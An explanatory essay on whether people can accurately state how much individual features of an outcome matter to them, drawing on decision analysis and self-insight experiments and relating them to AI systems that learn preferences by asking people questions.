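# Can people reliably say which individual features of an outcome they care about?

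## What it means to ask about one feature at a time

A feature query is a question about a single property of something a person might want. For someone choosing a flat, "How much does the commute matter to you?" is a feature query, while "Which of these two flats would you take?" is a comparison query, because it concerns the flats as wholes. Market researchers, economists and government analysts use feature queries to find out what people want, and designers of AI systems now do too. Psychologists have argued for half a century over whether people answer such questions accurately.

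For example, when someone is looking for a flat to rent, each flat is an outcome, the whole thing that the tenant judges. Rent, commute and size are its features (other writers call them attributes, criteria, objectives or cues). A weight is a number for how much a given change in one feature raises or lowers the outcome's value.

### Weights and the weighted sum

The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the standard formula for putting the features back together:

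V = (v₁ × w₁) + (v₂ × w₂) + (v₃ × w₃) + …

V is the overall value of an option. Each v is a score, usually from 0 to 100, for how desirable the option is on one feature, and each w is that feature's weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose the tenant is looking at two flats, and scores each feature on a straight line from the worst level on the market to the best:

| Feature | Worst (0) | Best (100) | Flat A | Flat B |
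|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | £1,500 | £900 | £1,200 (50) | £1,050 (75) |
| Commute | 60 min | 10 min | 20 min (80) | 45 min (30) |
| Size | 30 m² | 80 m² | 40 m² (20) | 60 m² (60) |

With weights of 0.5 on rent, 0.3 on commute and 0.2 on size, Flat A scores 53 and Flat B scores 58.5, so the tenant should take B. Swapping the weights on rent and commute puts A ahead, 59 to 49.5.

The weight of a feature depends on the range over which it varies. If every flat on the market cost between £1,000 and £1,050, the same tenant, with the same attitude to money, would have a weight on rent of about 0.08 instead of 0.5, because rents would differ so little. Nobody can therefore put a single number on the importance of rent without specifying the range of rents. The Government Analysis Function rejects weights that people give from the names of the features alone. It recommends "swing weighting",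 in which people imagine a flat at the worst level on everything, then say which one feature they would most like to move from worst to best. In everyday talk, "importance" may mean a weight multiplied by how much the feature varies, rather than the weight alone. Read this way, people's comparisons of apartment features in *Judgments of importance revisited* (Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius, 2019), such as "rent is more important than apartment size", made more sense.

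The weighted sum also requires preferential independence, which means roughly that the tenant's trade-off between rent and commute does not depend on the size of the flat.

The research uses two kinds of weight. A stated weight is the one the tenant reports. A revealed weight is the one a statistician infers from many of the tenant's choices or ratings. Self-insight is how closely the two match.

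Many AI systems learn by maximising a score. The formula for that score, the reward function, is often a weighted sum of features, so designers need weights. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) explains why an engineer should not simply write the weights down. A hand-written formula can omit something that becomes important in a new situation, and the machine then behaves badly because it maximises only what the formula includes. How a self-driving car should drive is also up to its user. Demonstrations are hard for people to give, and comparison queries are easy to answer but provide little information, since each has only two possible answers. So Basu and colleagues also ask people which feature was responsible for their preference. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses *contextual feature queries* for a similar purpose,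 while the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses only comparisons but makes an assumption, for each one, about which features the person attends to. AI assistants ask more loosely, through settings pages where users can say whether they want answers to be accurate, concise or creative. All of these are forms of query-based alignment, which is any method in which an AI system learns what people want, or what it may do, by asking them.

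### Six different questions

Feature queries come in at least six kinds, and they ask for different things.

| Kind | Put to the tenant | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the commute matter to you? | Whether the weight is above zero |
| Direction | Would you like a larger flat or a smaller one? | Whether more of the feature raises or lowers the value |
| Weight | How much does the commute matter against the rent? | The size of one weight relative to another |
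| Permission | May I take a flat for you at £1,300? | What someone else may do on the tenant's behalf |
| Cause | Did the commute make you choose this flat? | What a feature contributed to one particular choice |
| Open list | What matters to you in a flat? | Which features belong in the sum at all |

Direction is the easiest thing to state for rent, but it may not be for size. If a tenant wants room for a desk but dreads cleaning a third bedroom, the best size is somewhere in the middle, and whether the tenant prefers larger or smaller depends on the starting size.

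How much people care about a feature doesn't determine whether they would let someone else decide it. A tenant may care a good deal about the commute and still leave it to a trusted agent, or care little about an extra £20 a month and still object if an agent commits to it without asking. A system therefore can't infer permission to change the rent from the low weight a tenant gives it.

Cause is the kind most easily confused with weight. Basu and colleagues assume that the chance of a person naming a feature rises with its weight multiplied by the gap between the two options on that feature. For Flats A and B, with the first set of weights, the products are 12.5 for rent, 15 for commute and 8 for size. Rent has the largest weight, but commute has the largest product, and commute counted against Flat B, which the tenant chose. Basu and colleagues also mention a model in which a feature is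 a likely answer only if it favours the chosen option, in which case the tenant should say rent. Both are reasonable readings of "which feature was responsible?", so a tenant with perfect self-knowledge could give either answer.

Unlike all the other questions, the open list gives people no prompt. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) studied how complete such lists are, using decisions that mattered to the people making them, such as choosing a business school.

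Treating these questions as one has caused problems for researchers. In *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007) reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring how important a feature is and found that they agreed poorly. They attribute this to different methods measuring different dimensions of importance. Methods aimed at the same dimension did agree.

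Judging whether a feature is *present* is a separate task from all six. A surveyor can report that Flat A has 40 square metres without caring about size, which may matter to a tenant who can't measure it. Some AI work automates this judgment. In *FaST* (2025), a language model answers questions such as how much humour an explanation contains, and a later step learns from people's choices whether they want humour. People often do both tasks at once, however. A tenant who gives a flat "8 out of 10 for location" has mixed a judgment about where it is with a preference about where to live. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses PRISM, a public dataset on AI assistants that keeps the tasks apart. Its participants said how important it was that an AI model have qualities such as being factual. Later they rated how well a particular response did on each quality,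 and then how much that had led them to choose it.

### Repeatable answers and right answers

An answer can be unreliable or invalid. Bishop and Boyle (2018) study how to put money values on things without a market price, such as clean rivers. In *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, they explain the two terms using an archer. Reliability is whether the arrows land close together, and validity is whether they land around the bull's eye.

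A tenant whose true weight on rent is 0.3 might answer 0.5 on three separate days, which would make her answers reliable but wrong. If she instead answered 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, her average would be exactly right, but anyone who asked only once, as most surveys and AI systems do, could be far off.

Researchers test reliability by asking the same question again, but the results can be hard to interpret. After a week, the tenant may remember her first answer and repeat it. After three years, she may have a new job in another part of town, so a different answer would not be an error. Reliability also depends on the kind of answer requested. According to the Government Analysis Function, people tend to rank things in the same order each time, but are less consistent when they have to say how strongly they prefer one to another.

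Validity is the harder problem because nobody can observe the true weight. Bishop and Boyle make this point about the most a person would pay for something. That amount can't be observed because it is the sum that leaves the person exactly indifferent, and indifference is a state of mind. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Two methods that give the same result support each other, but both could be wrong in the same direction. For example, a tenant who likes to think of himself as thrifty may tell a researcher that rent matters most to him and also pick the cheap flats while the researcher is watching.

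### Four yardsticks for validity

Studies of self-insight compare what people say they care about with what they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had participants choose 100 times between two options (rental homes in some of the studies), each described on nine features. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The comparison assumes that the fitted model resembles how people decided. A weighted sum of all the features was the best description for only 40% of the participants. The others took short cuts, such as deciding on one feature alone. Older studies assumed that everybody used the full sum, so a person who accurately reported a short cut could seem to lack self-insight.

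The comparison also assumes that the analyst and the tenant mean the same thing by a feature. Size in square metres, for example, may be a poor measure of how roomy a flat feels. Chen and colleagues note that when stated and revealed weights disagree, the cause may be this kind of mismatch, or weights that change with the context, rather than poor self-insight.

Even a perfect estimate of the revealed weights would not establish what the tenant wants. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's behaviour from those that represent the person's actual interests. They name five circumstances that make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. Their clearest example is the company pension. At four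 American firms, between 25% and 43% of new employees had enrolled after six months if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if enrolment was automatic. If enrolment revealed how much people wanted to save, a change of paperwork would have changed what they wanted. When a first-time tenant who has never lived an hour from work takes the first flat the agent recommends, the weights revealed by that choice are similarly doubtful evidence of what the tenant wants.

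**Later choices.** A researcher can also ask the tenant now and see which flat she signs for in the spring. Many users of feature queries want to predict choices, and doing so requires no theory of what happens in the tenant's head. But a correct prediction is weak evidence of self-knowledge if a stranger could have predicted the choice equally well from what tenants generally want. A wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean that the tenant misreported what she wanted, either. Beshears and colleagues report that 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and their continued smoking does not show that all of them misreported their wishes. This test assumes that the later choice better expresses what the person wants, and that the person has not changed in between.

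If the tenant's weights exist before anyone asks, they should not depend on how the question is asked. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), states two versions of this principle. Description invariance means that preferences do not depend on the description of the options, and procedure invariance means that they do not depend on the method of asking. If a tenant's answers differ when they should match, at least one is wrong, but the test does not show which. Matching answers show less, since a person can make the same mistake each time. The tester must also be sure that the change was irrelevant. Adding the range of rents, for example, changes what the question means, so the answer should change too.

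The last test, reflection, is to show the tenant what her answers imply ("on these weights you would take Flat B, 45 minutes from work") and ask whether she stands by them. It treats the person's considered judgment as the final authority, which suits questions about what people want better than questions about what caused their behaviour. But informing people risks changing their minds for them. Beshears and colleagues give more weight to the choices of people with real training in a subject, but note that some "education" is little more than marketing.

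Not every yardstick works for every kind of query. Revealed weights can check the tenant's answer about how much a feature matters to her, but not her answer about what an agent may do, because her past choices don't show what she authorised. Checking an answer about permission requires her reflection, or her reaction when the agent does what she was asked about.

### Three starting points

Researchers expect different things from this evidence. The first expectation, limited introspection, goes back to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their judgments. On this view, when people are asked why they chose something, they offer a plausible theory that may happen to be correct. An outsider who knew the same theories should then be able to explain the choice about as well as the person who made it.

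Morris and colleagues argue that people often know how they made a choice, at least when it involved weighing several features, and that they know this better than an informed observer could work out.

The third position, constructed preference, is Slovic's. He illustrates it with Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's story about three baseball umpires, the last of whom says of his calls that "they ain't nothing till I call them". On this view, people often form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. The tenant may not have given the commute any particular weight until somebody asks how much it matters to her.

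## When a question about a single feature has a definite answer

Some feature queries have no answer, even for a person who knows her own preferences perfectly. "How important is rent to you?" has no answer unless it comes with a range of rents, and "May I leave this door open?" can also lack one. Decision analysts, who build weighted sums for people and governments, have worked out what such a question must specify, and what the person's preferences must be like, for a single answer to be right.

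### Weights and ranges

In *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of their textbook first published in 1976, Keeney and Raiffa (1993) start by asking how much of one objective a person would give up to improve another by a fixed amount. For the tenant, the question might be how much more rent she would pay each month for a commute one minute shorter. Suppose she says £10. An agent could act on that definite answer. A flat 12 minutes closer to work would be worth taking for an extra £100 a month, but not for an extra £150.

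Her weights do not follow from the £10 alone. If the commutes on offer run from 20 to 60 minutes, going from the worst to the best is worth 40 × £10 = £400 a month to her. Going from the worst rent to the best is worth the gap between them. Each weight is that feature's share of the total:

| Gap between highest and lowest rent | Value of best commute over worst | Weight on rent | Weight on commute |
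|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £400 | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 400 ÷ 500 = 0.80 |
| £1,000 | £400 | 1,000 ÷ 1,400 = 0.71 | 400 ÷ 1,400 = 0.29 |

The same tenant seems to care four times as much about commuting as about rent in the first row, but two and a half times as much about rent as about commuting in the second.

Ignoring the range can be expensive. Suppose an agent learns the weights 0.2 and 0.8 in a town where rents differ by £100, then uses them in a city where rents differ by £1,000. The agent will value each minute at £100, ten times what the tenant said, so it will pay an extra £900 a month of her money to save her ten minutes.

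Swing weighting avoids this. Starting from the worst flat in the city, the tenant would improve the rent first, since she values the £1,000 saving more than the shorter commute, which is worth £400 to her. She gives the rent improvement 100 points and the commute 40, because the commute is worth 40% as much to her. Dividing by the total of 140 gives weights of 0.71 for rent and 0.29 for the commute. In the town she would give the commute 100 points and the rent 25, so the weights would be 0.8 for the commute and 0.2 for rent.

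The idea is simple, but people find it hard to stick to. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, report that their students say they understand swing weights and then go back to rating importance, particularly for features they think they understand. Fischer (1995) found that people ignored a feature's range when they rated its importance directly. Parnell and Trainor's remedy is a grid with importance along the top and the amount of variation down the side, so people have to consider both. Analysts used it to compare about 100 US Army bases for the 2005 round of closures.

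Even a trade-off between two features can depend on their starting levels. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the mathematics of such models, Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a consultant choosing an office. He would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of his clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%. Starting from 78%, he might want another ten percentage points for the same five minutes. A weighted sum can represent this, because the scores on a feature need not rise in a straight line, but the analyst has to ask about particular levels rather than about "clients" in general.

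### When the other features change the answer

Even when the question states a range, preferential independence can fail, meaning that how much one feature matters depends on another. Suppose a renter would work at home three days a week if her flat had room for a desk. She would then commute twice a week instead of five times, and a minute off the journey would be worth £4 a month to her instead of £10. She can say accurately how much the commute matters in a flat with room for a desk, or in one without, but she has no single answer for flats in general.

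A group of features is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences between combinations of levels on that group don't depend on the levels at which the other features are fixed. The features are *mutually* preferentially independent if this holds for every possible group. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state the central theorem, which they trace to the economist Gérard Debreu and to Keeney and Raiffa. With three or more features, and given some technical conditions, a sum of separate scores can represent a person's preferences if and only if the features are mutually preferentially independent. With two features, the sum needs a further condition. No scores and weights will therefore reproduce all the choices of the tenant with the desk, however honestly she answers.

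She prefers a shorter commute with or without the desk, so "would you like a shorter commute?" has a definite answer even though "how much would you like it?" does not. Sometimes even the direction of a preference depends on the other features. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so they can't say which colour they prefer until they know the main course.

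Many decision analysts reply that such failures almost always come from a badly chosen list of features. They could replace the colour of the wine with how well it suits the food, since a better match is always preferable. For the tenant, they could replace minutes per journey with hours of travel per month, and her trade-off between travel and rent would no longer depend on the desk. This is a good reply, but somebody has to find the right feature before asking about it. An advertisement may give the journey time but not the tenant's hours of travel per month, which depend on how she would live in the flat.

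A weighted sum also needs a score for each level of a feature, and analysts usually get one by asking about that feature alone: which level is halfway between the worst and the best? Smith and Dyer show that accurate answers to this question can produce a wrong formula even when preferential independence holds. They imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, q, by the square root of its length in years, l, and by a term for how much she can consume, u(c). A sum can represent her preferences, but only after taking logarithms:

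ln(q × √l × u(c)) = ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c)

If an analyst asks her which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally say 0.6. But the sum requires the halfway point on the logarithmic scale, which is about 0.45. An analyst who uses 0.6 may rank possible lives in the wrong order.

This happens because an improvement in quality is worth more to her in a long life than in a short one. Scoring features one at a time therefore requires a second condition, called difference independence, which is that the size of an improvement on one feature must not depend on the levels of the others. Some theorists doubt that questions about the size of an improvement mean anything, because no choice corresponds to them. The economist Mark Machina wrote that he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". In Dyer's experience, people answer quite willingly, but so does the person in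 the example, and the analyst still gets the wrong formula.

### Two doors and a cat

Questions about permission can also lack a definite answer when features interact. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, consider a household robot that asks its user which features of the home it may change and leaves alone any feature it has no permission to change. They mention that open doors may let the cat escape, and that a user might allow open interior doors only while the exterior doors stay closed.

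Suppose a home has a hall door and a front door, and the cat gets out only if both are open. Leaving a door open saves the robot some time, which is worth 1 point to the owner. Losing the cat is worth -100 points.

| Hall door | Front door | Sum of the doors' separate values | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Shut | 0 | 0 |
| Open | Shut | 1 | 1 |
| Shut | Open | 1 | 1 |
| Open | Open | 2 | −98 |

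The robot asks whether it may leave the hall door open. The owner pictures the house as it is, with the front door shut, and says yes. Later the robot asks about the front door, and the owner, picturing the hall door shut, says yes again. Each answer is correct for the situation the owner had in mind. The robot then leaves both doors open, and the cat escapes. The robot's caution about changing things without permission doesn't prevent this, because the owner permitted both changes.

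Different weights would not solve the problem, since any sum that gives 1 point for each door alone must give 2 for both. To have a definite answer, the question has to say what it assumes about the front door. The answer to "May I leave the hall door open while the front door is shut?" is yes. The answer to "May I leave the hall door open whatever happens to the front door?" is no, although a robot that relies on that answer will shut doors unnecessarily. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that permissions can depend on each other in this way, but for most of their analysis they assume for simplicity that each feature is either free to change or not.

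### Weights that shift with bad news

The desk and the cat are invented cases, but experiments suggest that interactions are common in ordinary judgments. In autumn 2020, before American regulators had authorised a COVID-19 vaccine, Birnbaum (2021) asked 104 students in California how likely they would be to accept each of 119 hypothetical vaccines. *Multiattribute judgment* reports the results. The descriptions varied the price ($20, $400 or $10,000), the side effects (four levels, from sore arms to heart attacks) and the effectiveness (five levels, from 50% of vaccinated people falling ill to 10%). Some descriptions gave all three features and others only one or two.

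Because some descriptions left features out, Birnbaum could test whether people add up the effects of each feature. If they do, cutting the price from $10,000 to $20 should raise their intention to get the vaccine by the same amount whether or not they know anything else about it. But for 88 of the 104 students, price had a larger effect alone than alongside the other two features. The same was true of risk for 86 students and of effectiveness for 87. This fits averaging, in which each extra piece of information reduces the effect of the others.

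An average with constant weights failed too. It implies that safety should change the ratings of effective and ineffective vaccines by the same amount, but safety made a bigger difference for effective ones. When one feature was bad, the others mattered less. The model that fitted best moves 0.21 of the weight from the best-valued feature to the worst-valued one. The weight on effectiveness was therefore 0.17 when it was a vaccine's best feature, 0.38 when it was in the middle, and 0.59 when it was the worst. These weights are estimated from the students' average ratings, but 83 students individually showed extra weight on the worse features. A student who wanted to report a single weight for effectiveness would have had to decide which kind of vaccine to think of.

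Risk and effectiveness interacted even when the vaccine cost $20, if anything more strongly than the model predicted. The interaction therefore wasn't just a result of the $10,000 price, which most students could not pay whatever the vaccine was like. It is harder to rule out that students used the rating scale unevenly. Ratings that interact on one scale may simply add up on another, as with the quality and length of a life, and preferential independence would then still hold.

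Birnbaum's answer relies on earlier experiments on other topics. In one, people judged how much more likeable someone would be if they were understanding instead of obnoxious. They put the difference about twice as high for a loyal person as for a malicious one. Birnbaum argues that no rescaling of a sum can produce this result. Choices between gambles test this more directly. Suppose two gambles each have three equally likely prizes, and one prize is $2 in both. Birnbaum's model predicts that people will prefer the gamble whose other prizes are $40 and $44 to the one whose other prizes are $10 and $98. If the shared prize is $108 instead of $2, the model predicts the opposite preference. That reversal would violate preferential independence, which requires that the shared prize make no difference. Birnbaum counts more than 40 studies that found similar violations. For vaccines, the case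 against a rescaled sum rests largely on the analogy with these experiments.

A person's role can also change the weights. In 1979 Birnbaum and Steven Stegner gave people two estimates of a used car's value and asked for the highest price a buyer should pay and the lowest a seller should accept. People gave extra weight to the lower estimate when they took the buyer's side, but the pattern reversed in all 11 tests when they took the seller's. A question about what matters in a car may therefore need to specify whether the person is buying or selling it.

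### Means, ends and double counting

A tenant may say that being near a station matters to her when all she wants is a short journey to work. The station is a means to that journey, so whether "yes" or "no" is the right answer to "Does the station matter?" depends on the other features on the list. The station should get zero weight if the list already includes the commute, and some weight as a stand-in if it doesn't.

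When someone values a feature as a means to something else, their answer also depends on a belief about the world, which may be false. The tenant who wants to live near the station for a short journey won't get one if the trains are slow. Her answer will also go out of date if she buys a bicycle, even though she still wants a short journey just as much. One remedy is to keep asking why a feature matters until the person has no more reasons to give. Bond and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Baron's criticism that common decision aids fail to make people examine their fundamental values.

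The cat's owner doesn't care about doors as such, and the robot can ask "may I let the cat escape?" and get a definite no without anyone listing the combinations of doors. But asking about ends in this way requires the robot to predict which combinations will let the cat out. If it asks about a door instead, the owner has to make that prediction, and the owner knows the cat but not the robot's plans.

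When a means and its end are both on the list, one concern counts twice. This is why Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, want features to be "relevant, inclusive, nonoverlapping, and operational". Suppose the tenant in the city is given a list of rent, commuting time and distance from the office, and cares about distance only because it affects her commuting time. Thinking about each improvement by itself, she gives 100 points to rent, 40 to time and 40 to distance. If time and distance rise and fall together, a minute counts for £20 in the sum instead of £10, though she answered every question honestly. Features can be correlated without overlapping. Larger flats usually cost more, but a tenant who wants both to have space and to keep her money has two separate concerns, and both belong in the sum.

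### When a sum is close enough

Weighted sums often work well even when these conditions fail. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviewed research on predicting numerical outcomes, such as the grades of graduate students. Weighted sums predicted these outcomes better than experts' intuition did, even when the weights were not fitted to the data.

One reason is that many interactions change how much a feature matters without changing its direction. Suppose the tenant who values a minute at £10 in a small flat and £4 in a large one has an agent who prices every minute at £7. Between two small flats, the agent makes the choice the tenant would have made unless the nearer one costs between £7 and £10 more for each minute it saves. Between two large flats, the agent does so unless the extra cost is between £4 and £7 per minute.

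Stewart (1996) tested additive models on simulated decision makers whose true preferences he knew. He left out criteria, mixed criteria together and made the answers inconsistent. The models still recovered the true rankings well, as long as these faults were moderate and the simulated analyst put enough effort into the modelling. However, the simulated preferences were additive over an ideal list of criteria, so the result is better evidence about incomplete lists and inconsistent answers than about real interactions between criteria.

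Dawes's result may show that an agent can serve the tenant well with rough weights, but it doesn't show that she reported her own weights accurately. If sums with quite different weights predict almost equally well, a good prediction is weak evidence that the weights are right.

A sum is least reliable when a feature can make the outcome better or worse depending on the other features, as with the doors, and when a machine searches for the option with the highest score. The sum for the doors is correct in three of the table's four rows. The fourth row has the highest score, so a robot that maximises the sum will always leave both doors open.

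## Experiments in which the real cause of a choice is known

When a tenant says she took a flat because of the commute, nobody can check whether she is right. Experimenters avoid this problem by changing one feature for a random half of the participants and keeping everything else the same. If the two halves' judgments differ by more than chance would explain, the feature made the difference. The experimenters can then ask participants whether they think it did.

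### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported a series of small studies of this kind. In the most famous one, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected them.

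In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising pairs like this doubled how often students gave the related answer (here, "Tide"), from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

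People also credited features that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Students found the scene equally moving with or without the description, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

### A job applicant with five planted features

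An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson describe in the same paper, comes closer to an ordinary feature query than the stockings experiment, since few people would expect the position of a pair of stockings to matter. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her a superb academic record, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. A blog post, *Our Minds Are Black Boxes*, gives the number of participants as 128.

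The women rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. Then they reported how far each feature had raised or lowered each rating.

To check the reports' accuracy, the experimenters calculated each feature's actual effect on liking. For example, if women who read about the coffee gave an average liking of 5.0 and the others gave 4.6, the coffee raised liking by 0.4. The five actual effects were then correlated with the five average effects that the women reported. A correlation near 1 means that the reports matched the pattern of actual effects, and a correlation near 0 means that they were unrelated to it.

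A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much more or less they would like someone if they knew she was quite attractive.

| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
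| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose answers correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. On the other three ratings, the women and the observers were wrong in much the same way.

The observers matter because a correct answer is weak evidence of self-knowledge if a stranger could have given it too. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. The same standard suits feature queries, since there is little point in asking a particular tenant what she cares about if her answers contain only what everyone believes about tenants.

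However, the study is weaker evidence on this point than the table suggests. Each correlation is based on only five features, so it has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The women could have had a fair idea of what made them like the applicant, and the study might have missed it. The evidence that they agreed with the observers is stronger, because agreement was high for all four ratings. The correlations also compare group averages, so they would not show whether a woman who was unusually put off by the coffee knew it.

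Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the experiment with 96 business students, varying only the academic record, the coffee and the accident. They told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant, as if they were hiring, and the other half to memorise as many details as possible. Each group had 12 pairs of actual and reported effects, one for each of the three features on each of four ratings. The correlation between actual and reported effects was 0.25 among the students who formed an impression, too low to distinguish from chance, and 0.97 among those who memorised the file.

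The two groups gave similar reports (a correlation of 0.85), but the features had affected their ratings differently, so the memorisers' greater accuracy did not come from better theories about themselves. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that people who form an impression draw small conclusions as they read and then forget the details behind them. On this account, the memorisers kept the details but had no opinion until someone asked for one. They then worked one out from common beliefs about what a car accident or a good degree implies about a person, and used the same beliefs to explain it. If this is right, a tenant who scores flats on a spreadsheet should explain her choice more accurately than one who chooses a flat on her first impression of it.

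### Getting cause and effect backwards

The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression to influence judgments of separate features. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested whether people notice this happening to them. They showed each of 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian lecturer. He was warm and respectful of his students in one interview and cold in the other, where he said that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

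Students who saw the lecturer act warm liked him much more than those who saw him act cold (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most students who saw the warm version also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, compared with hardly anyone in the cold group. To check that he had not simply smiled more when acting warm, the researchers showed both films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in each. Because the films were silent, this check can't rule out a difference in how strong his accent was.

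The researchers asked some of the students whether their liking for the lecturer had affected these ratings, and most said no. They asked others whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Students who had seen the cold version said that all three had made them like him less. They had apparently mistaken an effect of their dislike for its cause. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the lecturer's accent and manner may have been unattractive all along. If so, these students were partly right, and those who saw the warm version were wrong to think that his accent and manner had not made them like him less.

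Even so, the result is a problem for feature queries. If a tenant dislikes a flat because the landlord was rude but says the kitchen put her off, an agent who believes her will look for a flat with a better kitchen.

### Marking one person's answer

All these experiments establish causes for groups, so they can't show whether any one person's answer is right. Of 100 students who memorised the words that hint at "Tide", about 20 would name it, but about 10 would have named it anyway. If all 20 denied that the words had influenced them, about half would be right, but the experiment couldn't show which ones. Nisbett and Wilson also ran a power saw outside a room where students were watching a film. The noise did not lower the film's average ratings, though 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one of theirs. If the noise annoyed some students and made others concentrate harder, the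 effects could have cancelled out, and some of the 55% could have been right.

Nisbett and Wilson partly answered this objection by comparing how many students reported an influence with how many the memorised words had probably influenced. When asked directly about the words, no students reported an influence on some of the answers, while on others more than twice as many reported one as had probably been influenced. These totals would not match even if we knew which students had been influenced. But the totals are rough, because a rise of ten percentage points among at most 81 students is about eight people per word.

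Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a conjuring trick to test individuals' explanations of their choices more directly. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, for some pairs, asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected face instead.

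Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting everyone who picked out a swapped photograph in a later interview, the researchers put the total at no more than 26%. People spotted more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but it made no difference whether the two faces were similar. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a trick. The researchers call the failure to notice a swap choice blindness.

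Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared 163 explanations of swapped faces with 228 explanations of real choices from a later experiment. They counted words and analysed meanings statistically, and found very few differences.

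These results don't show that three quarters of the explanations were false. Someone who chose a blonde woman and then says he chose her for her dark hair is certainly wrong about his reason. But other participants gave the reason for their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn face. Many explanations fitted both faces. A participant who says "I like big eyes" may be telling the truth about his taste, and even about why he chose the first face, although he is holding a photograph of the second.

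The mistake also starts with memory, since these participants were already wrong about which face they had chosen when they began to explain why. A tenant explaining why she took her flat knows which flat she chose. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that invented reasons are the norm in everyday life, but their evidence doesn't establish it. If true and invented explanations look alike, a confident, detailed answer doesn't prove self-knowledge, and the proportion of each remains unknown.

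The same laboratory later induced the opposite error. In Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), *The right face at the wrong place*, people who reached the face they wanted by making an incorrect movement rejected it, often with great confidence, and their later preferences shifted as a result. Giving reasons can also change preferences, so asking people about their preferences may alter them.

### Theories or observations

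Nisbett and Wilson infer from these mistakes that people explain their choices with plausible theories. People deny real causes and report false ones, so they can't be reliably observing how they reach a judgment. People who only hear the experiment described make the same mistakes, most likely because both groups draw on the same common beliefs. For example, a man explaining why he enjoyed a party asks himself why people enjoy parties, decides it's because they like the other guests, and perhaps checks that no one he dislikes was there.

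The argument also applies to correct answers, since a common belief is often true. The psychologist Norman Maier had found some support for this in 1931. He asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually brushed one cord so that it swung, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by making a pendulum. Slightly less than a third said the hint had helped. But some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody, and all of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not. Perhaps those who gave the right answer had also just picked the most plausible cause they could remember.

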